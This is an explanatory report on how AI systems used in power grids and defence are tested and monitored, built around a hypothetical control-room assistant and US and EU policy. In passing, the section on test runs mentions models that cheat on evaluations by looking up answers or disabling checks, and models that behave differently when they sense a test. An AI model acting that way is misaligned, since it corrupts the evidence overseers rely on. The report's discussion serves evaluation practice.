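# AI evaluation ecosystems for critical infrastructure and defence

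## AI in critical infrastructure and defence, and what reliability means

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, including electricity, water, transport, communications and health care. The organisations that run these systems have started to build AI models into them, and armed forces have started to do the same in intelligence work and command. A model used in this way is an embedded AI system, one component of a larger system of machines, software, people and procedures. Its effects depend on what the other components do with its output.

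Anyone who relies on such a system needs to know how often it will fail, and when. An evaluation ecosystem is the connected set of methods, data, facilities, people, standards and decision rules used to find this out, both before the system enters service and throughout its use. Engineers and officials disagree about how much of this work must come before deployment. Some want the measurements first, others would field systems quickly and measure them in use, and others doubt that tests of a model can by themselves justify a safety-critical use.

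### What the models put out, and who acts on it

The operators of a high-voltage grid keep the flow on every line below its limit. Congestion occurs when more power is heading for a line than it can safely carry, and operators have to relieve it before the equipment overheats or disconnects itself. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a working control room, helps with this job. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the tool offers operators a set of different plans for preventing congestion up to 24 hours ahead. The operators choose among the plans and remain in full control of the network.

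*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes other tools in the same industry, including machine-learning forecasts and systems that give control-room staff real-time recommendations. People act on these outputs too, but an error in a forecast is harder to see than an error in a plan, because a demand forecast that is 5% too low looks like a good one until the evening peak.

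In a white paper quoted by the American Public Power Association, NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, says that running the system in real time takes ever more attention, vigilance and abstract reasoning. NERC says this is leading many to consider AI.

The best-known defence case is Maven, a project that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) established in 2017. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the audit office of the US Congress, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. Military commands use the detections to locate objects, and the system directs analysts to unusual or significant activity in near real time. Analysts can catch false detections more easily than missed objects. They can see that a flagged truck is actually a bus,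 but they may never look at a frame in which the software missed something if it has directed them elsewhere. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026.

In all these cases, a person decides what to do with the AI's output before it has any effect. But *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) includes agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously among the kinds of AI that infrastructure operators may come to use. The output of such an agent is itself an action, such as disconnecting a suspect machine from the network, so any check on it has to be in place beforehand.

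### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Developers usually report it as accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Reliability is a different property, which engineers defined long before language models existed.

The definition that matters most in US policy comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, adopted it for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from that framework, defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". To apply this definition, someone has to write down what is required, get agreement on what counts as a failure, and specify a length of time and a list of conditions. Failure is harder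 to define for a piece of advice than for a pump. An accuracy score normally comes with neither a length of time nor a list of conditions, and the same standard defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, without reference to time.

A system's operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work and for which evidence exists. A power transformer's envelope depends mostly on temperature and load. An AI model's envelope is harder to define because nobody can list in advance every way in which future inputs might differ from the test data. Sheh and Stanley use a similar idea when they describe plant-monitoring systems whose operators watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity".

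Power grids sometimes operate outside the range their planners expect. In Texas in February 2021, record cold drove demand to a record peak of 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 for a typical winter peak and 67 for an extreme winter (Kroposki, 2025, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*). Testing a model on every winter up to the extreme case would have given no evidence about its behaviour at that peak.

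Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written exam on switching rules may be a valid measure of whether a model knows the rules but a poor measure of whether it gives good switching advice when two power lines are already out of service. Validation, by contrast, applies to the system. NIST, again following an ISO standard, defines it as confirming with objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use have been met.

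Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) produce evidence that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose. A system can pass verification and still be useless. For example, the specification for a control-room tool might require an answer within two seconds and forbid any reference to a switch that does not exist. The tool might comply every time and still give advice that no operator wants. The definitions of these terms are not fully settled. NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in August and asked the public to comment on how it defined all four.

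In military procurement, engineers do developmental testing while designing a system, to find faults and check it against the specification. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions so that testers can learn whether it does its job in the mission. A benchmark run in a developer's office is developmental testing, regardless of its score.

### A worked example: the grid control-room assistant

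A hypothetical AI assistant in the control room of a regional grid reads the state of the network and recommends switching actions, which open or close circuit breakers to take a line out of service, bring it back or reroute power. An operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. Before buying the assistant, the grid company tests it on a benchmark of 500 network situations with known right answers, and it gets 485 (97%) right.

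In service, the assistant makes 40 recommendations a day, or 14,600 a year. If it errs as often as it did on the benchmark, about 438 of those will be wrong, a little more than one a day.

Under the ISO definition, the same score would be expressed as the chance of running for a given period without an error. If the system makes 40 recommendations a day and each independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance of an error-free day is 0.97^40, or about 30%. The chance of an error-free week is about 1 in 5,000. The score alone is not enough to judge whether that is acceptable.

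The benchmark score does not measure how serious the errors are. Many of the 438 errors expected each year may be merely wasteful, such as a switching sequence with two more steps than necessary, but others could be dangerous. When operators open a line, its power moves at once to the neighbouring lines, and if those are already near their limits, protective equipment may disconnect them as well and spread the outage. Closing a breaker onto a line where a crew is working could kill someone. The benchmark counts each of these errors as one wrong answer, so the score would be 97% whether the company faced about four dangerous errors a year (1 error in 100) or about 88 (1 in 5). At the lower rate, there is also an 86% chance that none of the 15 wrong answers on the benchmark is dangerous, so even a careful engineer who read all of them would probably find nothing alarming.

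The 30% figure was calculated on the assumption that errors occur independently, but a model is likely to do worst in situations unlike those in its training data, and on a grid such situations cluster during storms. Suppose the year has ten storm days and half of the assistant's advice on those days is wrong. That accounts for 200 errors. The other 238 are spread over 355 ordinary days, about half of which would pass without any error. Over the year, the assistant is still right 97% of the time. A benchmark with storm situations in the same proportion as the year would include only about 14 of them in 500, and the assistant could fail half of those and still score 97%.

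What reaches the network depends, finally, on the operators. They will catch some of the bad advice, but their attention is not constant. One of Kroposki's slides carries the heading "Regular Weather Can Cause Lots of Alarms", and a storm presumably causes more. If operators catch nine errors in ten on ordinary days and half of them in storms, the year looks like this:

| | Recommendations | Wrong | Caught by operators | Carried out |
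|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 ordinary days | 14,200 | 238 | 214 | 24 |
| 10 storm days | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole year | 14,600 | 438 | 314 | 124 |

The storm and catch rates are made up, and a real control room might do much better or worse, but the same arithmetic applies to any similar pattern. In this example, four fifths of the harmful actions fall in ten days of the year, when the grid is least able to withstand them. Measuring the 97% more precisely would not reveal this. The grid company would have to test the assistant specifically on storms, together with the people who will use it.

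NIST's 2023 framework recommends that accuracy measurements use test sets representative of expected conditions and account for how people and AI work together. It also states that some types of failure can cause more harm than others. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it.

### How the "AI evaluations ecosystem" became policy

The phrase entered US federal policy as a heading in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the plan to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. CSET also notes that the plan's measures are proposals and are limited to the tools of the federal government.

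The section under that heading is short. In the full text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio describe evaluations as the AI industry's way of assessing performance and reliability, and as potentially "a critical tool" for defining and measuring both in regulated industries. Over time, they write, regulators should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Five recommendations follow:

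- NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), should publish guidelines and resources with which federal agencies can evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law.
- NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies should support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models.
- CAISI should bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building evaluations.
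- The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation should invest in testbeds where researchers can pilot AI systems in secure, real-world settings, in sectors including agriculture, transport and health care delivery.
- The Department of Commerce should convene the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the institute, to establish new measurement science and identify proven techniques and metrics that work at scale and across systems.

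The testbeds come closest to what the grid assistant needs, because a pilot in a realistic setting can include operators and bad weather. But the section does not define reliability, set a threshold that a system must meet, or require power companies or other operators to test a system before switching it on.

The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or other areas where lives are at stake. Yet it also calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry and devotes a separate section to speeding up AI adoption in the Pentagon.

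Since 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have often written "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" to comply with an executive order, which keeps the existing legal definition (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The evaluations work has progressed under either name. NIST (2026) lists draft guidance on automated benchmark tests and a publication on monitoring after deployment among its responses to the plan. CAISI has also published evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. These evaluations assess models, but a grid company buys a model as part of a product for use in a control room. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which audits the plan as of 27 August 2026, found no public record yet of how agencies use such findings in decisions about critical infrastructure.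 It attributed the gap partly to confusion within the AI industry about what benchmarks are relevant to.

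## What an evaluation ecosystem consists of and how it differs from a benchmark

The grid company in the example has a benchmark and a score of 97%. To learn how the assistant will behave in its own control room, and to keep that knowledge current after a software update, it needs the rest of an evaluation ecosystem. Someone defines what to measure and builds test data, keeping part of it from the developers. Qualified evaluators run the tests in testbeds and simulators that reproduce the conditions of use, and report the results to a common standard. The system enters service if it meets thresholds agreed beforehand. The company then monitors it in the field and reports incidents. Monitoring data and incident reports supply material for revised tests, which evaluators run again whenever the model changes.

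NIST worked on several of these parts in 2026. It finished a report on monitoring, drafted two guides to testing and opened a small platform where it tests models itself.

### Defining the quantity and building the test data

Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. A developer may claim that a model can reason mathematically when the benchmark only counted correct answers to maths problems. The grid assistant's vendor would make the same mistake if it advertised "safe switching advice" based on a benchmark that counted matches with an answer key.

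The company cares about harmful advice that its operators carry out. Suppose it measures this as harmful actions per 1,000 recommendations, counted separately for ordinary days and storm days. The invented figures used so far give 1.7 on ordinary days and 250 on storm days. Each result comes from multiplying the assistant's error rate (1.7% on ordinary days, 50% on storm days) by the share of errors that operators miss (10% and 50%).

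*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to measure such components separately. (The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.) Separate measurement matters to the company because retraining the model might lower the error rate but would not stop operators from approving plans without reading them.

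The people who build the test data use this definition to decide which situations to include and which outcomes to count as failures. Without it, they are likely to test whatever a computer can grade. The International Network warns that automated grading favours qualities that are easy for a machine to score, even when those are only proxies for the quality of interest.

The vendor cannot do validation alone. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a possible international standard, points out that validation requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation's requirements. A model's developer is unlikely to know how its eventual users will work with it. The users know what they need but lack the developer's technical insight.

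NIST built its TEVV-Athlon framework, the draft numbered AI 200-2, around the organisation's objectives. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages:

1. Articulate and organise: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and builds the tests.
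3. Apply and measure: it runs them.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for its decisions.

NIST calls the resulting assessment a TEVV-Athlon. The organisation tests the system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks that relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the grid assistant, an Event might be a simulated storm shift with two operators on duty. A Tool might be the software that records which recommendations the operators accept, and a Block might be the share of errors they miss.

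NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026, and the centre's news list showed no final version in early December. The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, counts this as a strength because people tend to turn a checklist into the goal. NIST makes a related point in the draft when it discusses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. But because the draft allows this flexibility, two grid companies could each complete a TEVV-Athlon for the same product using different Events, and their regulator could not compare the results.

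Once the company has chosen a quantity to measure, it can write test situations. It has to keep some of them from the vendor, because a model trained on a benchmark's contents, or even on its format, may score higher than it would on unseen material. The International Network recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large collection does not need as large a share for adjustment. The network describes adjusting the test on the items used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

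If the company reserves a quarter of its 500 situations for the reported result, it has 125. Only three or four of those will be storm situations if storms are as common in the benchmark as they are during the year, so the company would have to write many more storm situations on purpose.

A third party might also hold the data. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme in which it acts as a neutral host. According to NIST (2026), a data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task, and a model provider submits a model. NIST runs the model on the data in an isolated environment, so developers cannot train on the test items. It then publishes the score and its uncertainty on a leaderboard.

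An operator could in principle use AITE to test models on the layout of its own grid, which it would not want to publish because attackers could study it. In its *FAQs* about the programme, NIST promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material, so classified military data would need a different host.

The platform is still small. NIST launched it with results from one model on three tests, covering quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and video events. NIST plans to expand it in four phases towards hundreds of tests but has set no dates, because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many outsiders take part. None of the three tests involves controlling infrastructure or performing a military task, and NIST cautions against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. AITE also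 tests the model without the people who would use it, so it could help the company estimate the assistant's error rate but not how many errors the operators would miss.

### Testbeds, evaluators and the test run

A simulator can test how the assistant deals with the effects of its own recommendations, which a single written question about switching cannot. When a line is opened in the simulator, its power shifts to the neighbouring lines, and the assistant has to base its next recommendation on the changed network. Evaluators can replay a February storm at normal speed, with alarms sounding and real operators at the desks, and nobody gets hurt if someone closes the wrong breaker. They can also run the same storm without the assistant to find out whether the operators do better with it.

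Evaluators call this last kind of comparison an uplift study. The International Network leaves uplift studies out of its guide, but NIST has drafted separate practices for them and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

A simulator matters more for AI than for most equipment. Engineers normally manage a complicated system by testing its components one at a time and then testing how they fit together. NIST explains in its 2025 outline that this is difficult with AI models because their unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to reason about how they affect the rest of the system. A component that works well in one evaluation may do worse in deployment, where people interact with it differently. Without a simulator, the company will first test the assistant and its operators together during a real storm.

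The Wilson Center reports that the National Science Foundation has funded testbeds in fields including agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems. Electricity is not among the fields the Wilson Center names.

The tests also need people who can run them properly. Language-model specialists may not notice that a recommended switching sequence would endanger a line crew, and a grid engineer may not know that rewording a question can change a model's answer. One way to qualify evaluators would be to give several of them the same system and check that their results agree within the expected error, though this would not show whether they are independent of the vendor.

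Without such a check, the company may not recognise a bad measurement. Evaluators often use a second AI model to grade open-ended answers, and an unchecked grader might give full marks to a fluent switching plan that omits a safety step. In its guide for outside evaluators, the International Network advises comparing the grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample, but nobody has to demonstrate that they can follow the guide.

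Evaluators then have to run the tests the same way and report them in the same detail, or the company cannot compare one product with another. In January 2026 NIST released draft practices, numbered AI 800-2, for automated benchmarks, in which software poses the questions and grades the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST wrote them for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. It acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective but thinks they may be particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short. Comments closed on 31 March, and in early December the centre's news list showed no final version of this draft either.

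The International Network reached a preliminary consensus on similar practices after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits much of it to CAISI's own work. The network's fuller guide followed in July 2026 and builds on AI 800-2. It recommends that evaluators:

- score every model's answers by the same rules, even if they adapt the prompts to each model;
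- put each question to the model several times, since answers vary even at the setting that should remove randomness;
- begin with a small run to catch bugs, and report the final result with its uncertainty;
- keep full logs, together with the model version, the provider, the code version and all settings;
- read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as looking up answers online or disabling a check that the model would have failed.

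The record of provider and settings matters to the grid company because the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it and how. Suppose the vendor's 97% came from a full-size model in a data centre, while the control room, which has no internet connection, runs a compressed copy on a local server. The score then describes a different system from the one the company uses, and the company can discover this only if the evaluator recorded which version it tested.

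Even with better records, a model may behave differently when something in a question suggests that it is a test. The International Network asks evaluators to report any sign of this in the model's output, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and how to measure that is still an open research question.

Both guides have large gaps for a buyer of safety-critical systems. NIST's AI 800-2 concentrates on capability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make reliability a separate objective and to require repeated runs, which the draft treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The International Network's guide does not cover building new tests, testing AI agents, probing for weaknesses as an attacker would, or interpreting results. A grid company that followed it would run its test well but have no guidance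 on whether a score of 97% is high enough.

### Setting the threshold for deployment

A threshold connects the result to a decision. The company should set it before the results arrive, because managers who have already paid for the product will later be tempted to choose a threshold that it meets. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model.

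Suppose the company will tolerate at most two harmful actions per 1,000 recommendations, in any weather. The assistant passes on ordinary days, with 1.7 per 1,000, but fails in storms, with 250. The company can still use it within a narrower operating envelope by switching it off on storm days, which would reduce harmful actions from 124 a year to 24. The company would also lose 200 correct recommendations when its operators are busiest. And if the forecast misses a storm, the assistant will still be on when the storm arrives.

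The two-per-1,000 limit is invented, and it is unclear who should set the real one. The TEVV-Athlon draft has no common pass mark, and the International Network leaves interpretation to others. The Princeton University researchers pointed NIST to aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. To copy this, a grid regulator would first have to sort a switching assistant's possible errors by severity.

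Without a threshold, testing can become paperwork. Marks, whose career has been largely in technology risk assessment, warns that an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

### Field monitoring, incident reports and retesting

Tests before deployment mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce everything that happens in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) therefore calls for measurement to continue after release. The report, which NIST published in final form in March as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which the last column of the table applies to the grid assistant.

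| Category | What it measures | Example for the grid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Harmful recommendations per 1,000 |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Answers that arrive too late to use |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How long operators look at a plan before accepting it |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to feed it false line readings |
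| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines | Advice that breaks an operating rule |
| Large-scale impacts | Its wide downstream effects | Outages that spread to neighbouring regions |

To monitor functionality, the company logs each recommendation with the grid readings behind it, the operator's response and what happened next. An analyst compares the error rate with the rate measured in tests before deployment. If it has risen by more than an agreed amount, the company reviews the assistant or takes it out of service.

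The control room has no answer key, and the number of recommendations that operators reject can be a misleading substitute for one. On ordinary days in the example, operators reject 214 bad recommendations a year and carry out 24. If they come to trust the assistant and catch only half of its errors, rejections fall to 119, which looks like an improvement, but harmful actions rise from 24 to 119.

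An engineer can see the change only by re-checking a random sample of the accepted recommendations in the simulator. Checking 100 a week would find about nine bad recommendations a year before the operators' attention slipped and more than forty a year afterwards. For Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, the equivalent check is to search a sample of images in which the software flagged nothing.

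Rao and colleagues found that correct answers in the field are often late, costly or unavailable. They also describe how hard it is to detect drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. On a grid, drift might begin when a large data centre connects and changes power flows in ways not covered by the model's training data. The logs may also be split, with the assistant's records at the vendor and the breaker records at the grid company. One workshop participant asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment with no outside connection, as on many military networks. Others said it was unclear what anyone planned to do once a monitor detected an anomaly.

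AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, documents such problems and practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on solving them, but it contains no method for doing so. The grid company would therefore have to design its own monitoring, including the sample of 100 a week.

A company learns about its own failures through monitoring, and other companies that use the same product learn about them through incident reports. Suppose an AI assistant recommends closing a breaker onto a power line where a crew is working, and the operator notices in time. No newspaper covers it, but every other company using the assistant would want to know. If nobody reports the fault, each company has to discover it for itself, and an operator at one of them may not notice in time.

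This part of the loop is weak for AI. Several public databases of AI incidents exist, but according to Rao and colleagues each uses its own criteria, and workshop participants said current efforts depend heavily on news coverage. Participants also saw few incentives to report. Reporting may expose a company to legal claims, and its activity logs may contain personal data that it cannot share without consent. The Princeton researchers recommend learning from US aviation's system of anonymous, structured reports. NIST has published practices for incident readiness and response, but they cover incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, not failures in a control room.

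The last part of the loop is to revise the tests and run them again. The breaker incident should become a test case, but once the company has described it to the vendor, the vendor may train on it, so it can no longer serve as withheld data. The company can give the vendor the original and write new variants of it for the withheld set. The International Network recommends numbering each version of an evaluation so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it.

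In its 2025 outline, NIST notes that evaluation results apply only for a time, because a system's surroundings change and some AI systems keep learning in use. Vendors also replace their models, and workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with the releases. Suppose the vendor installs a new model that scores 98% instead of 97%. Over a year the assistant would make 292 errors instead of 438, a reduction of a third. But if the new model improves only on ordinary days, the 200 storm errors remain. If operators catch the same shares of errors as before, harmful actions fall only from 124 to 109. The company has to repeat the storm tests to find this out, because its earlier results apply only to the old model.

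### The two approaches compared

| | One-off benchmark | Evaluation ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model | The model with its software, operators and procedures |
| Timing | Once, usually before purchase | Before deployment, during use and after each change |
| Conditions | A fixed set of tasks | The whole operating envelope, including storms and equipment failures |
| Decision served | Which model to prefer | Whether to use the system, where, and within what limits |
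| Response to failure | A lower score | Investigation, restricted use, a report to other users and new tests |

Benchmarks are still useful in an evaluation ecosystem. The International Network suggests using automated tests as a baseline or first screen, alongside periodic human review. The grid company could test six competing products on its 500 situations in an afternoon. If four recommended opening switches that don't exist, it could rule them out and test only the other two in its simulator.

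An ecosystem is far more expensive than a benchmark. Participants in NIST's workshops named the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff as barriers, and both will be harder for a small rural utility to overcome than for a national grid operator. Utilities that use the same product could share withheld data, evaluators and incident reports, but each would still have to test the assistant with its own operators and on its own network.

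### Whether agencies use the results

This work is worthwhile only if the results influence what people buy and deploy. In its audit of the AI Action Plan, the Wilson Center credits CAISI with a working evaluation function, but it found no public information on how agencies use the results in purchasing or infrastructure.

The audit shows a similar pattern across the whole plan. Of its 103 recommendations, the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54, and was working on nine. The auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. The administration had made the most progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document. An evaluation report is one such document, which a department can publish without any agency changing what it buys.

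The Wilson Center's explanation, confusion about which benchmarks are relevant, is probably only part of the reason. In addition, CAISI assesses models rather than the finished products that agencies and utilities buy. Without a threshold, a procurement officer who reads that one model scored below another has no rule for turning the difference into a purchase decision.

The government has started to build the connection through procurement. In 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal purchasing. GSA says the two will develop clearer and more consistent ways to test AI systems before agencies use them, in support of USAi, GSA's AI platform for federal staff. This could eventually supply the common tests and reports that buyers need. However, it covers tools for government employees, and privately owned power companies do not buy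 their control-room software through USAi.

Agencies also learn little from past purchases. The Wilson Center cites a GAO finding that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI acquisitions. An agency that doesn't record how its last purchase performed has little to compare with the test results for the next one.

The audit relied on public sources, so it may have missed agencies that consulted an evaluation without announcing it. The Pentagon in particular has reasons to keep such decisions secret. But grid companies and state regulators can copy only the practices they can find in the public record.

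## The case for measuring before deployment

The grid company in the example could run its tests before it switches the assistant on, or it could switch the assistant on and see what happens. People who want the measurements first argue as follows:

1. Anyone who puts AI into a critical system accepts a risk on behalf of the people who depend on that system.
2. To judge whether the risk is acceptable, they need evidence of how often the AI fails, and how badly, in the conditions of use.
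3. Measurement supplies this evidence.
4. Measurement must therefore come before deployment.

If the company installs the assistant because of its 97% score, it unknowingly accepts 124 harmful actions a year, 100 of them on storm days. Testing the assistant with the company's own operators in simulated storms could reveal the problem before anyone gets hurt.

An assistant can be worth deploying even if its failure rate is not low. Operators also make mistakes without one, and if they would take 200 harmful actions a year on their own, 124 with the assistant is an improvement. But the company can know this only if it has measured both rates.

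The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that evidence gathered after deployment comes too late. This is easier to defend when the error is closing a breaker and energising a line that a crew is working on than when it is adding two needless steps to a switching plan. People who want AI fielded quickly, including the Pentagon's leaders, reject the assumption. Some safety engineers reject step 3 instead, because they doubt that tests of a model can supply the evidence at all.

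### Sound judgement, law and trust

Someone who calls measurement a "precondition" may mean that deploying AI without it is irresponsible, that doing so is illegal, or that the people who would have to rely on the system will refuse to.

The claim about responsibility is a standard for judging decisions. If the company skips the tests and has no accident for ten years, it has been lucky, but its managers still took a risk without knowing its size. The legal claim is true in some places and false in others. Even where it is true, a vendor may be able to satisfy the law with a test that gives the buyer little information.

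The claim about trust is a prediction that may be wrong. An insurer without a failure rate has little basis for setting a premium and may refuse cover. But operators may come to trust the assistant after a month of fine weather, which is no evidence of how it will perform in storms.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has published arguments of both kinds. In CSIS's *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, Ian Reynolds writes that the risks of using AI in national security are "unacceptable" unless the AI is reliable. He imagines a defence analyst who relies on a language model to follow fast-moving world events. Reynolds wants the government to fund benchmarks for such tasks and to involve universities and think tanks in writing them, since AI companies and government agencies both have their own interests.

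Reynolds's argument is about responsibility, and it requires more than the benchmark he proposes. The benchmark would measure how often the model misreads events, but not how often the analyst notices the mistake.

In CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan argue that the US government cannot deepen its use of AI in national security without tested systems it can trust. They regard benchmarks as the first step towards deciding who is responsible and liable when AI agents make decisions that people used to make. They also expect military users to tend to favour smaller language models, which behaved differently from larger ones in CSIS's own tests. A commander therefore cannot assume that a large model's results apply to the smaller model on a vehicle.

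This has not held up well as a prediction. In July 2025, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote that there were no testbeds or test guidance specific to frontier AI in defence. The Pentagon had just announced contracts for such systems with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, so its officials evidently did not need the testbeds in order to buy.

Measuring how a system fails in a particular use may also be beyond current methods. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the plan's evaluations ecosystem but described the science of evaluating AI capabilities as still in its infancy. If such failures can't yet be measured, anyone who accepts the four steps has to conclude that the use must wait.

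### Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons

Anthropic reached that conclusion about one military use in February 2026. The Pentagon was already using the company's models widely for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It wanted Anthropic to agree to "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved.

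In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive objects to mass surveillance mainly because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, so a more accurate model would not change his mind (Amodei, 2026). His objection to fully autonomous weapons could lapse. He thinks they may eventually prove critical to national defence, but that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them today and the necessary guardrails do not exist yet. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but according to Amodei the Pentagon did not accept.

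The statement contains no failure rate, test result or threshold. It could mean that Anthropic knows the models fail too often, or that nobody has shown that they don't. The second reading is enough for the argument, because the burden of proof is on whoever wants to deploy. The first would need figures, which few organisations are better placed than Anthropic to produce. Amodei also writes that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that trained troops show every day. To test that claim, someone would have to measure how often soldiers misidentify targets in the same situations.

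Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. That position relies on the person who remains involved to catch errors. The grid operators catch fewer errors in storms, and a soldier approving targets under fire may do no better. If so, a partially autonomous weapon needs the same measurements as a fully autonomous one, with the soldier included in the test.

The Pentagon's public reply addressed Amodei's character and motives, not reliability. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, an undersecretary, called him "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the US military personally. The accusation raises a serious question about who gets to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and that it may choose another supplier. Declining to sell a model for one purpose does not give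 a supplier control of the military. But if only a few companies can build such models and they all decline, they effectively veto that use.

The Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and then did so. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Whether the designation is lawful is a separate matter from whether the models are reliable enough for weapons.

### The EU AI Act

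The European Union is making measurement before deployment a legal requirement for some infrastructure. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III).

The EU narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* defines it as a component that serves a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A safety function is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems intended solely to assist users or improve performance. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the failure criterion can cover systems that at first glance have nothing to do with safety.

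The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, is stricter about infrastructure. It counts an AI system as a safety component there only if the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. An EU member state must also have formally identified the operator as a critical entity. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls this a "narrow gateway". The draft gives these examples for electricity:

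| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drones that guard a site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions |
| Forecasts of demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warnings to the control centre of a likely outage | No | They are one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
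| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link to the potential harm |

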